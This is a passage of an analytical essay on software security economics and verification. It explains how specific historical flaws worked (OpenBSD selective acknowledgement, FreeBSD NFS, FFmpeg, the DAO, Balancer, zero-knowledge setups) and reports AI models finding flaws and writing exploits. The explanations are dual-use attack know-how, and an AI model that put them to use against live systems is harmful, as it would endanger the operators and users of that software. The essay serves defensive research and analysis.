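2. The server now reads a record out of alignment. It takes one of the attacker's secrets for a password, and the attacker knows that number and sends it.
3. The server outputs the next cell and deletes the supposed record. In doing so it writes an address over the cell that holds the victim's password.
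4. The attacker can work out that address, sends it as the password, and receives the victim's secret.

The other version keeps the pairs in a plain array and searches it from start to end. It stores no addresses, so a flipped bit can't change where the server looks. Dullien lists five possible effects of a flip and argues that an attacker who can't flip bits could get the same information with at most 10,000 extra inputs. An attacker who flips a bit in a password they know could instead have withdrawn the pair and stored it again under the altered password. Flipping a bit in a password they don't know gives them another password they don't know.

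Dullien's proof implicitly defines a program as unexploitable by a given attacker if corrupting its memory gives that attacker no significant advantage over someone who can only send ordinary inputs. Here the 10,000 extra inputs amount to 10,000 more guesses, which raise the chance of success by about one in 430,000.

The result counts against the strongest version of the claim about rules, since even an attacker with unlimited intelligence gains almost nothing from the flip. But it covers only one flip in a 45-line program, and two steps of the proof rely on inspection of the code. Dullien himself expects unexploitable programs to be the exception when attackers have enough time to prepare, and he cites several flaws that most experts wrongly thought harmless.

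In both versions, the processor ran the server's instructions only in an order the code allowed, and the attacker stole the secret without running any code of their own. A defence that only keeps a program on its permitted paths would therefore not have detected the theft.

### A number both below and above a bound

Carlini and colleagues describe a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD has since patched it. The reasoning behind the flaw is simple enough to check by hand.

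When one computer sends data to another over the internet, it numbers the bytes, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. If bytes in the middle go missing, a feature called selective acknowledgement lets the receiver confirm the separate ranges on either side. The sender keeps a list of holes, which are the ranges not yet confirmed. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list has one hole, from 11 to 14.

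OpenBSD deleted any holes that a new acknowledgement covered. If the acknowledgement started beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, OpenBSD also added a new hole to the end of the list. If one acknowledgement did both when the list had only one hole, the code tried to attach the new hole to the one it had just deleted. To cause this, an acknowledgement would have to start at or before 11 and also after 20, which looks impossible.

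But the numbers wrap around to zero when they reach their maximum. To decide whether $a$ comes before $b$, OpenBSD calculated $a-b$ and checked whether the result was negative. With 8-bit numbers, a signed result can only lie between −128 and 127, and anything outside that range wraps by 256. The method gives sensible answers for numbers that are close together. For example, 250 comes before 5, because $250-5=245$, which wraps to −11. It goes wrong for numbers about half the range apart. Take an acknowledgement that starts at 145, wraps past 255 and ends at 16:

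| Test | Subtraction | Result in 8 bits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is 145 before 11? | 145 − 11 = 134 | −122 | Yes |
| Is 20 before 145? | 20 − 145 = −125 | −125 | Yes |

Any start from 139 to 148 passes both tests. The actual numbers have 32 bits, so the attacker's start had to be about two billion away from the genuine ones.

OpenBSD checked that the end of the range lay among the bytes in transit, but it didn't check the start. This omission was usually harmless, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming 1 to 10. If OpenBSD had also checked the start, all the numbers would have been close together and the two conditions could never both have held.

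The flaw let an attacker crash the machine remotely at will, but not control it. OpenBSD stopped when it tried to write to a null address, which points to no usable memory, so the attacker had no chance to program what Dullien calls the weird machine.

Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, reported on research into several implementations of selective acknowledgement, including OpenBSD's. They found a different flaw in OpenBSD's code, and this one remained for more than six years afterwards.

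Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in another operating system, FreeBSD. Its network file server copied part of each login message into a 96-byte space, but the rule guarding the copy allowed about 400 bytes. The excess overwrote the data that determine which instructions the processor runs next. An attacker could therefore make the operating system run fragments of its own code in a new order and take over the machine without logging in.

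### What fuzzers can recognise

Fuzzing is a way of testing for flaws like these two. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers also keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further, which works much better than using purely random inputs.

Fuzzers can still fail to produce the one input that triggers a flaw. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs, yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed since 2010. FFmpeg divides each frame into numbered slices and records in a table which slice owns each part of the picture. It used the number 65,535 to mean that no slice owned a part, but a frame could have enough slices for one to be given that number. FFmpeg then treated an empty position as part of that slice and wrote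 outside its own memory. Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, and random changes to them are very unlikely to produce the 65,536 needed to trigger the flaw. Carlini and colleagues doubt that the flaw would be easy to exploit.

A fuzzer would have detected the crash if it had generated the right video. But it can trigger a logic flaw, such as the one in Mara's file server, without detecting it, because the server just sends a file as usual.

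Fuzzers can find logic flaws automatically, but a person first has to think of a condition that expresses the policy and write it down for the tool to test after each input. One such condition is "nobody receives a file without an entry for that file in the table".

### Rice's theorem

No tool can correctly report, for every program, whether that program can ever break a given condition. This follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property. A non-trivial property is one concerning what programs do that some programs have and others don't.

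The proof is short. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send the salary file to a stranger. Take any program $M$ and build a new program $P$ as follows:

1. $P$ runs $M$ in isolation and throws away its output.
2. If $M$ finishes, $P$ sends the salary file to a stranger.

$P$ leaks the file exactly when $M$ finishes. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved no procedure can do. The same construction works for other properties. If a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property, then in step 2 $P$ behaves like some program that has it. Otherwise, the argument uses the opposite property.

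A universal checker must therefore sometimes raise a false alarm, miss a real flaw or give no answer. Because real computers have limited memory, the question is again decidable in principle, but a program with only 300 bits of memory has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states to check.

Like the theorem about permission systems, this one rules out only a universal method, so people can still prove that a particular program is correct. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, proves properties of its own C++ code. Its tools automate most of the reasoning, but people or language models have to supply the loop invariants, which are statements that remain true on every pass through a loop. No algorithm can find these for every program, but once someone proposes one, a proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid.

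Attackers don't need a universal procedure either, since they are looking for a flaw in one program. Rice's theorem therefore favours neither side, and the outcome depends on the program and how much work each side does.

### Contracts whose code is the rulebook

Smart contracts are a severe test of rule-based defences. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds money and pays it out as its code directs. Anyone can send it requests and study its code, which lets researchers measure what an attack costs. Usually nobody approves individual payments, and Category Labs notes that there are no chargebacks, so the code is nearly the only defence.

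The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, lost a large part of its money in 2016 to a flaw in the order of its steps. In simplified form, an investor who wanted to leave called a function that did the following:

1. Look up how much the fund owes this investor.
2. Send the money.
3. Record that the fund now owes nothing.

The investor could be another smart contract, and on Ethereum, sending money to a contract can make that contract's code run. When the fund paid the attacker's contract, that code requested the same payment again. The fund had not reached step 3, so its records still showed the full debt and it paid once more. Category Labs describes how the attacker collected ether, Ethereum's currency, several times in a single transaction.

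The fund checked its records on every request, but step 2 handed control to a stranger while those records were out of date. Dullien counts a half-finished state as harmless only if the program will reach the intended state whatever the attacker does. Here the attacker could act before the program reached that state. Recording the payment before sending the money would have prevented this attack.

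Some people argued at the time that a transaction the code permits can't be theft, because the code was the agreement. Most of the Ethereum network decided otherwise and changed the ledger so that investors could recover their money. They were enforcing an intention that the contract's rules didn't express.

### Balancer

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts. Users trade one token for another against a shared pool, and the pool's code calculates the price. On 3 November 2025, attackers drained pools in Balancer's second version on several blockchains. According to Balancer's own figures, reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, they stole $121.1 million, of which $45.7 million was protected or recovered. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts the total above $125 million, including losses at other projects that had copied the code.

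The cause was a rounding error. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains that when a user asked for an amount of a token, the pool converted it to a common scale and rounded it down, when it should have rounded up. Suppose each unit of a token counts as 1.05 on that scale. A user who takes 19 units receives 19.95 in value, but the pool calculates the price for only 19, about 5% too little. If the user takes 19 million units, the error is still less than one unit, too small to notice. The programmers knew about the rounding and wrote in a code comment that its impact "is expected to be minimal".

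Some pools also let users trade the pool's own shares and briefly owe it shares. The attackers used borrowed shares to take out most of the real tokens, which left the pool with amounts so small that rounding mattered. They then made trades in which the pool undercharged them, and each one reduced the value behind the shares. Finally, they bought back the shares they owed at the lower price and kept the difference. Every trade satisfied every condition in the code, but the sequence caused harm, much as two harmless commands together gave Lena the right to read the salaries.

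Several specialist firms had reviewed Balancer's code before the attack. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of its own part:

- In April 2021 it reviewed code that did not yet contain this flaw. It found similar rounding errors with a fuzzer and wrote Balancer a guide to the subject.
- In October 2021 it reported the flaw itself in a different type of pool. Its reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit it, so they gave it "undetermined severity" and recommended more fuzzing.
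- In September 2022 it reviewed the type of pool that the attackers later drained, but the mathematical library with the flaw was outside the scope of the review.

OpenZeppelin, another auditing firm, had also reviewed earlier versions. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) wrote in OpenZeppelin's analysis that the firm did so before Balancer introduced the part the attackers used.

Certora had gone further in 2022, using formal verification to prove that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total and that nobody can create new shares unless the pool's assets increase. Neither property limits how a trade can change a share's value, so the attack didn't violate them. The proofs also replaced the mathematical library with a simplified version, which can hide small rounding errors.

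Certora has since named two properties that would have exposed the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back must never leave the user with more than before, and no operation may reduce the value of a share. Both are short and sound obvious, but Certora admits it identified them in hindsight. According to Trail of Bits, the industry did not consider rounding a serious danger in 2021, because the largest thefts came from stolen keys and faulty access control. Attackers turned to arithmetic errors as easier targets became scarce.

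For the claim about rules, Balancer is strong evidence that a patient search finds ways to violate the unverified properties of a complex system. It is much weaker evidence against formal verification, because nobody had used the prover to check the property that failed. It also supports Dullien's warning about judging exploitability, since professional reviewers had seen the flaw four years earlier and couldn't say whether it mattered.

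### The first attacks on zero-knowledge circuits

Some smart contracts require a cryptographic proof instead of trusting a person's word. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A privacy pool uses these proofs to let people withdraw a deposit without showing which deposit was theirs. Developers write the statement as a circuit, a system of equations that only somebody with the right secret should be able to satisfy, and a contract verifies each proof before it pays.

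zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes how the first real attacks on zero-knowledge proofs exploited a skipped setup step, rather than the subtle gap in the equations that specialists had expected. Groth16, a widely used proof system, needs a setup in which participants contribute random numbers. The software begins with two of the verifier's parameters set to the same placeholder value, and the last step of the setup makes one of them random. Two projects, Veil and Foom, skipped that step. This left the two parameters equal, so anyone could produce a proof that the verifier would accept, even for a false statement.

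zkSecurity calls the attack on Veil, a privacy pool, the first known malicious exploit of a live zero-knowledge protocol. In February 2026, an attacker made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether each and emptied the pool, which held about $5,000. Foom, a lottery, had about $1.4 million at risk a few days later, but well-meaning hackers got there first and took the money into safekeeping.

In both cases the cryptography was sound, and no one has reported a flaw in the circuits. The failure came from a false assumption about how somebody had installed them. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* says that installation is usually outside the scope of an audit, although a very simple request to an AI model finds this mistake immediately.

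In June 2026, attackers twice drained Aztec Connect, a system its developers had already retired, taking roughly $2.2 million each time. According to zkSecurity, the first attack bypassed a check in the contract that processed transactions. The second exploited a circuit that lacked one equality condition, so an attacker could take a victim's funds and substitute different outputs, and the proof would still be valid.

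## What it costs to find a flaw, and who finds it first

The OpenBSD flaw sat in public source code for 27 years, and several professional reviewers missed the rounding error that attackers used to empty Balancer's pools. Such flaws usually do no harm until someone finds them. Whether a rule-based defence holds in practice therefore depends on how much searching it takes to find its flaws, and on whether attackers or the people who could fix them have searched more. Saltzer and Schroeder thought it very hard to estimate how much effort finding a particular error would take. The effort is easier to reason about for large numbers of errors, because luck averages out.

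### Why testing pays off so slowly

Suppose testers try inputs at random, and flaw $i$ turns up at an average rate of $r_i$ per hour. The chance that nobody has found it after $t$ hours is $e^{-r_i t}$. If the testers fix each flaw as soon as it turns up, the program's failure rate after $t$ hours is a sum over all its flaws:

$$E(t) = \sum_i r_i\, e^{-r_i t}$$

This falls very fast for a single flaw, but not for a mixture of flaws that turn up at different rates. Two imaginary programs with 70 flaws each show the difference. In the uniform program, every flaw turns up about once in 100 hours. In the mixed program, ten flaws each turn up once in 10 hours, another ten once in 100 hours, and so on in steps of ten times, up to ten that each turn up once in 10 million hours.

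| Hours of testing | Uniform program: time between failures | Mixed program: time between failures | Mixed program: flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 hours | 21 hours | 53 |
| 1,000 | 31,000 hours | 213 hours | 43 |
| 10,000 | effectively forever | 2,130 hours | 33 |

Ten times as much testing makes the mixed program only ten times as reliable, because a flaw's expected contribution to the failure rate after $t$ hours of testing, $r e^{-rt}$, is largest when $r = 1/t$. After 1,000 hours, the testers have removed the flaws that turn up every 10 hours, and the ones that turn up every 10 million hours hardly ever appear. Most failures come from flaws that turn up about once in 1,000 hours, and once those are removed, most come from the next rarer group. When flaws are spread evenly over powers of ten like this, the total failure rate is roughly $k/t$, where $k$ is the number of flaws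 in each tenfold band divided by 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). For the mixed program, $k$ is about 4.3.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, reached this result by an analogy with thermodynamics. They argued that the failure rate can't exceed $k/t$ for some constant $k$, and that large systems stay close to that limit over a wide range of $t$. Their result matched measurements that an engineer named Adams had made on IBM's mainframe operating systems. It also explains a rule of thumb among safety engineers that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures. But a program reaches the limit only if its flaws vary widely in how often they turn up. The uniform program shows that flaws needn't vary this way, so the case for the $1/t$ law in real software rests mainly on data such as Adams's.

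Brady and colleagues say the same equations apply to any consistently defined type of bug, including bugs that leak classified information, if there are enough bugs of that type for statistics. They also warn that a test result depends on the tester as much as on the program. A team that concentrates on one area soon stops finding much there, but somebody else who is given the software often finds important bugs quickly. Similarly, the 2019 study of OpenBSD's selective-acknowledgement code missed the flaw that Mythos Preview later found.

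### One attacker against ten thousand times the effort

The Anderson among those three is Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, not the Anderson who described the reference monitor in 1972. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, he applied the same kind of arithmetic to a contest between two people. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. Brian's job is to find the flaws before Paddy does. The computer runs Windows 2000, which Anderson supposes to have a million bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours of testing.

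Paddy has a day job and manages 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him the benefit of 10 million hours a year. In one year, Paddy can expect to find

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 1 \text{ bug},$$

and the same calculation gives Brian 10,000. But those are 10,000 out of a million, so the chance that they include Paddy's bug is only 1%. (The paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100 million hours of testing. The slip makes Brian look better than he is.) To have a 90% chance of having already fixed whichever bug Paddy finds, Brian would have to remove 90% of all the bugs, which would take about 2.3 billion hours.

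Anderson mentions some ways out of this trap. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy can make up for it with a hundred helpers or a grey market for swapping bugs. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs at once. Or the designers could make the security-critical part small enough for people to find all its bugs, as the 1972 report called for. If that part had only 100 equally obscure bugs, Paddy would take 10,000 years on average to find one. Anderson doubted that vendors would build such systems soon, because small trusted cores make work harder for the application developers vendors want to attract.

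All the bugs in this example are equally obscure. One might expect Paddy to do worse if they varied, because he would spend much of his time rediscovering easy bugs that Brian had already fixed. The formula for the mixed program allows us to check. If a defender has searched for $h_D$ hours and an attacker using the same methods has searched for $h_A$ hours, the expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed is

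$$k \ln\left(1 + \frac{h_A}{h_D}\right),$$

or roughly $k\,h_A/h_D$ when the defender has done far more. For the mixed program with 70 flaws, a defender with Brian's lead of 10,000 to 1 leaves the attacker an average of 0.0004 flaws, which is close to perfect safety. But if a program has a million flaws spread over seven powers of ten, $k$ is about 62,000, and the same lead still leaves the attacker about six. Variety doesn't rescue Brian. He has to outspend Paddy by a factor considerably larger than $k$, and $k$ grows with the number of flaws.

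This strongly supports the modest version of the claim about rules, that large unverified systems can be broken with enough search. It doesn't support the claim that every system can be, because the attacker's advantage disappears as the number of flaws approaches zero.

### Buying more machines

Paddy had only his own time, but today an attacker can rent computers. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much this helps. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twenty-five of the programs came from a Google test suite in which every program contains a known vulnerability, so they could count how many of those vulnerabilities fuzzing found.

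The researchers simulated large fleets instead of running thousands of machines at once. They halved every recorded time for each doubling in the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share each discovery instantly and waste no effort on coordination, so real fleets would do somewhat worse.

On this measure, 512 machines found in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to find. That follows almost automatically from how the times were scaled. The result for new vulnerabilities is more informative. Each time the number of machines doubled, the fuzzer found roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities within a fixed time, so a steady supply of new ones required exponentially more machines. In the mixed program, likewise, each tenfold increase in testing removes only about ten more flaws.

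Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month should find at most five more. This favours a defender who searches first, because an attacker using the same fuzzer would have to pay for many more machines to find even a few bugs that the defender missed.

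The pattern is empirical, and it had exceptions in both directions. On some programs, even exponentially more machines brought less than a steady gain. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, the fuzzer AFL's code coverage unexpectedly began growing faster after a slow period, and it continued at that pace when Böhme and Falk extended the test to three months. A fuzzer that is finding little may therefore still find more if it keeps running.

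### Getting a better searcher

Böhme and Falk varied only the fuzzer's speed. An AI model that reads code searches differently, and it changes the rates $r_i$ themselves.

Suppose a new tool multiplies every rate by the same factor, say 100, so that an hour of search now counts as 100 old hours for both attackers and defenders. Once both have used the tool for long enough, the ratio $h_A/h_D$ is the same as before, and so is the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found. Ross Anderson proved a similar result about source code in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Publishing the code makes flaws easier for attackers to find, but it helps defenders equally, so neither side gains in the long run.

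The proof assumes that there are enough flaws to treat statistically, that they are independent, that people discover them at random and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson stressed that these assumptions fail in real systems, and he thought the interesting questions were about how they fail. Several of them fail when AI systems search for flaws.

Capable models don't speed up the discovery of every kind of flaw equally. Years of fuzzing missed the FFmpeg flaw because random changes to ordinary videos almost never produce enough slices to trigger it. A model that reads the code can work out what is needed and construct the frame deliberately. Defenders' past testing therefore gives them little head start on flaws of this kind, and whoever uses the new models first has the best chance of finding what older tools missed. This is an argument for giving defenders early access, as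 Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

Paddy also benefited because different testers find different bugs. If attackers and defenders run the same model, their findings may overlap much more. Carlini and colleagues gave each copy of Mythos Preview a different file to reduce overlap between copies. The more two searches overlap, the more likely the defender has already fixed what the attacker finds. An attacker can reduce the overlap by using a different model or directing the same one differently.

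Keeping source code secret may also protect less than it did. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from programs sold only as machine code, then use both versions to look for flaws. They report that it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. As of April 2026, the vendors had not patched any of these flaws and Anthropic had not made them public, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

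Some theorists had long argued that defenders should plan for a searcher of this kind, while others thought this too pessimistic. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) traces the assumption to cryptography. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted ciphers that could resist an attacker with unlimited computing power. In the 1970s, Diffie and Hellman took into account that real attackers have limited computing power, and modern cryptography grew out of that change. But cryptographers still assumed that an attacker would find any feasible algorithm for breaking a system. Pavlovic calls this attacker an "omnipotent programmer" and asks why theory should limit the attacker's computing power but not their ingenuity.

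He proposed that defenders could gain some security from the difficulty of inventing an attack. He also questioned the common view that a defender must cover every route while an attacker needs only one. That is true only until the attacker gets inside. After that, the attacker has to hide every telltale sign, because the defender needs to notice only one. The point about detection still seems right. The proposal to rely on limited ingenuity is weaker now, because companies rent out by the hour the ingenuity that was scarce in 2011. A defence designed against the omnipotent programmer does not become weaker as attackers get cleverer.

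### What a search cost in 2026

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost several hundred dollars.

The $50 figure is the easiest to misuse. It is the cost of the one run that succeeded, and as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. Someone who wanted only this flaw should have expected to spend closer to $20,000. Even that is a rough estimate. If every run had the same chance of success, one success in a thousand would be statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 1 in 180 and 1 in 40,000, which puts the expected cost between roughly $4,000 and $800,000. But the runs didn't have equal chances, because the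 model had ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the search started with the most promising ones.

A similar search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000. It found several important vulnerabilities besides the one with the slices.

These prices cover only finding flaws. Using a flaw to take control of a program is a separate task, and until recently models were bad at it. Carlini and colleagues measured the change using flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Mozilla had fixed them all in Firefox 148. Opus 4.6 wrote working exploits for them twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers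 but did not produce a working exploit.

According to a footnote, the exploits attacked a test program that imitated one of Firefox's processes, without the sandbox that normally confines that process or the browser's additional defences. A successful exploit therefore escaped the JavaScript engine, not Firefox. The 181 successes also came from repeated attempts on a set of known flaws, so they don't represent 181 different flaws. Even so, the difference between the two models on the same task is hard to dismiss.

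Another test covered more software. Carlini and colleagues took about a thousand code repositories from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of what the program does next at tier 5.

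| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (each) | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1, at tier 3 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

At the lowest severity level, Mythos Preview did a little more than twice as well as its predecessors. At the highest, they had no successes and it had ten, all on fully patched programs. A better searcher evidently doesn't improve all results by the same factor, and the gains here were largest in the results that matter most to an attacker. Still, ten successes in 7,000 single attempts is about one in 700. Most entry points survived one attempt, but that is little evidence of how they would fare after a thousand.

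Anthropic designed, ran and reported all these tests, and it sells the model. Its reports of crashes are easier to trust than its severity ratings, because a crash is unambiguous and maintainers can confirm the flaw when they receive the report. Severity is a matter of judgement, so Anthropic hired outside specialists to review 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. On that basis, Carlini and colleagues estimated that their unreviewed findings included more than a thousand critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

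A search that costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$ is profitable on average when the target is worth more than $c/p$. An attacker who wants only one flaw in OpenBSD should expect to spend $20,000, so the flaw must be worth more than that to them. Veil's skipped setup step was so easy to find that even a pool holding about $5,000 was worth robbing. Cheaper searches expose targets that used to be safe because they were worth too little to justify the expense.

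### Do the flaws run out?

Security specialists ask whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, meaning whether a defender who searches hard enough can hope to finish one day. They usually call flaws sparse if finding and fixing them noticeably reduces the number left, and dense if there are always plenty more. The mathematical definitions are stricter. An ordered set is dense if there is always another member between any two, as with fractions, and sparse otherwise, as with whole numbers.

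Dan Geer, a security analyst, thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough that someone could usefully buy up the world's supply. Schneier thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones would still help a lot. Spring (2023) quotes both in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* but is more pessimistic than either, arguing that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

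Spring's argument starts from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding what programs will do, and hence for listing all their vulnerabilities. The usual objection is that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited. Spring answers that a program connected to a network or a keyboard can receive input forever, and that even a modest isolated program has far too many possible states to search. Spring therefore sees no reason to doubt that the supply of vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited, and advises organisations to focus on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in.

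The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't prove the premise. Although no procedure can list the flaws of every program, a particular program can still have a finite number of them. The permission check on Mara's file server, for instance, can have none. Counting bad inputs also exaggerates the number of mistakes. Huge numbers of different acknowledgements would have crashed OpenBSD, but they all depended on one missing check. Spring also sets design flaws aside, so the argument doesn't cover every way software can do the wrong thing.

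Evidence from real software is a better guide, and it mostly suggests that flaws in large programs are "dense". Ross Anderson cites a study of public vulnerability databases by Eric Rescorla, which concluded that finding vulnerabilities depletes the supply very slowly. After allowing for possible bias in the data, Rescorla couldn't rule out that the rate of discovery wasn't falling at all. In its blog post *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, AISLE takes a middle position. The company considers security bugs finite but nowhere near exhausted, and says that each better tool exposes flaws that earlier tools couldn't reach.

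Firefox seems to fit that description. Mythos 5.2 did better there than 5.1, even though earlier searches had already removed the easier bugs. Repeated searching was using up the flaws each model could find, while better models could find more. These results don't show how many flaws remain in total, because there may be some that no current tool can find.

Large programs also keep changing. Anderson expected new code to cause most failures in a mature product, so that a vendor who adds features quickly enough can cancel out all the gains from fixing old bugs. A program that stays the same can in principle run out of flaws, but a browser that gets new features every month has to be searched again each time, so we may never learn whether its flaws would run out.

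In April 2026, Schneier still considered it an open question whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists the number of vulnerabilities, and how hard the subtle ones are to find, among the unknowns that will decide the answer. Schneier thinks new code could become free of easily findable flaws if developers search for them before release. He is not as optimistic about software already in use, because finding a flaw there doesn't remove it.

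### The time it takes to install a fix

The calculations so far apply to defenders who fix a flaw as soon as they find it. But Ross Anderson mentions that IBM typically fixed a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported it. Vendors need time to write and test a patch, and customers often have good reason to delay installing it because it can stop a critical system from working.

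We can add this delay to the race. Suppose that attackers find a particular flaw at rate $a$, defenders find it at rate $d$, and a fix takes a further time $w$ to reach the machines that need it. The flaw does no harm if the defenders find it first and the attackers then fail to find it during the delay. The chance of that is

$$\frac{d}{a+d}\; e^{-aw}.$$

If a better tool multiplies both $a$ and $d$ by the same factor, the fraction doesn't change, which agrees with Anderson's theorem. But the exponential gets smaller, because attackers can search much more during the same delay. The table shows the effect of making both sides 20 times faster.

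| Attackers' average time to find the flaw | Defenders' average time | Delay before the fix is in place | Chance that attackers find it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 year | 3 months | 11% |
| 6 months | 18 days | 3 months | 45% |
| 6 months | 18 days | 1 week | 13% |

A tool that makes both sides equally better at finding flaws therefore helps attackers overall, unless repairs speed up too. To return to the original risk, defenders would have to cut the repair delay by the same factor of 20, from three months to between four and five days.

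The first reports on Mythos Preview suggest that repairs initially lagged behind discovery. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Testing had taken only about a month, and human review of the most serious findings slowed the reports to maintainers, so this early figure isn't an estimate of how many flaws will stay open. It does show that repairs were limited by how fast people could check findings, write patches and persuade everyone to install them, while a model could produce thousands of findings in a few weeks.

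Brian had the same trouble. Anderson joked that Brian would have reported so many bugs that Microsoft would be automatically discarding his emails.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anderson noted in the early 2000s that most attacks over networks already used published vulnerabilities for which patches existed. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The two that Anthropic published need a privilege that most well-secured machines withhold from ordinary users, which limits their danger. Exploits can still be written quickly enough to be a problem for anyone who installs updates once a month.

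Because of this danger, Rescorla suggested that it might be better, on balance, not to look for flaws. If flaws are so numerous and independent that attackers are unlikely to rediscover any given one, then finding and fixing it barely protects those who install the patch, while announcing it makes it easy to attack everyone who doesn't. Other economists argued for earlier disclosure or more liability for vendors. Rescorla's argument depends on rediscovery being rare, and AI searchers weaken that assumption. If many people can run similar models on the same public code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, so leaving a flaw alone offers less protection than it did in 2004.

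Whether flaws are sparse or dense affects what a defender should do about the delay. If they are sparse, each installed patch is a lasting improvement, and a short period of frantic patching might be followed by a much quieter one. If they are dense, another flaw soon replaces the last, so the defender needs fast updates indefinitely and some way of limiting the damage in the meantime. For some equipment, neither is possible. Schneier points to internet-connected cameras, cars and industrial machinery whose software has no security team behind it and sometimes can't be updated. For such a device, $w$ is infinite, and a single findable flaw leaves it permanently exposed.

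## What formal verification proves and how such systems have fared

A device that can never receive updates is safe only if its software had no usable flaw when it left the factory. A proof that no input leads to a forbidden result can establish that, while searching for flaws can't. Researchers have proved small programs correct since at least the 1960s. More recently they have done the same for a few substantial real programs, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler, and others have attacked or tested the results.

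### Proving a bounds check

Suppose Mara can ask the file server for part of a file. She sends a starting position $o$ and a number of bytes $n$. The file has 1,000 bytes, numbered 0 to 999, and the server should refuse any request that runs past the end. The programmer writes this check:

$$o + n \le 1000$$

The check would be correct in ordinary arithmetic, but the server stores numbers in 64 bits, so a sum that reaches $2^{64}$ wraps around to zero. If somebody sends $o = 2^{64} - 6$ and $n = 10$, the server calculates a sum of 4, accepts the request and reads memory that isn't part of the file. Only about one pair of numbers in $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ triggers the flaw, so a tester trying a million random pairs a second would need nearly 600 years on average to find one.

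A proof starts from a specification, which here has two parts. The precondition, which must be true before the code runs, is that the server holds exactly 1,000 bytes for this file. The postcondition, which must be true afterwards, is that the server has sent nothing from outside positions 0 to 999 and, if all the requested bytes lie inside the file, has sent exactly those bytes. Without the requirement to send the requested bytes, a server that refused every request would count as correct.

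The programmer changes the check to $n \le 1000$ and $o \le 1000 - n$. The proof that the server never sends anything from outside the file is short:

1. If the server sends anything, both conditions were true.
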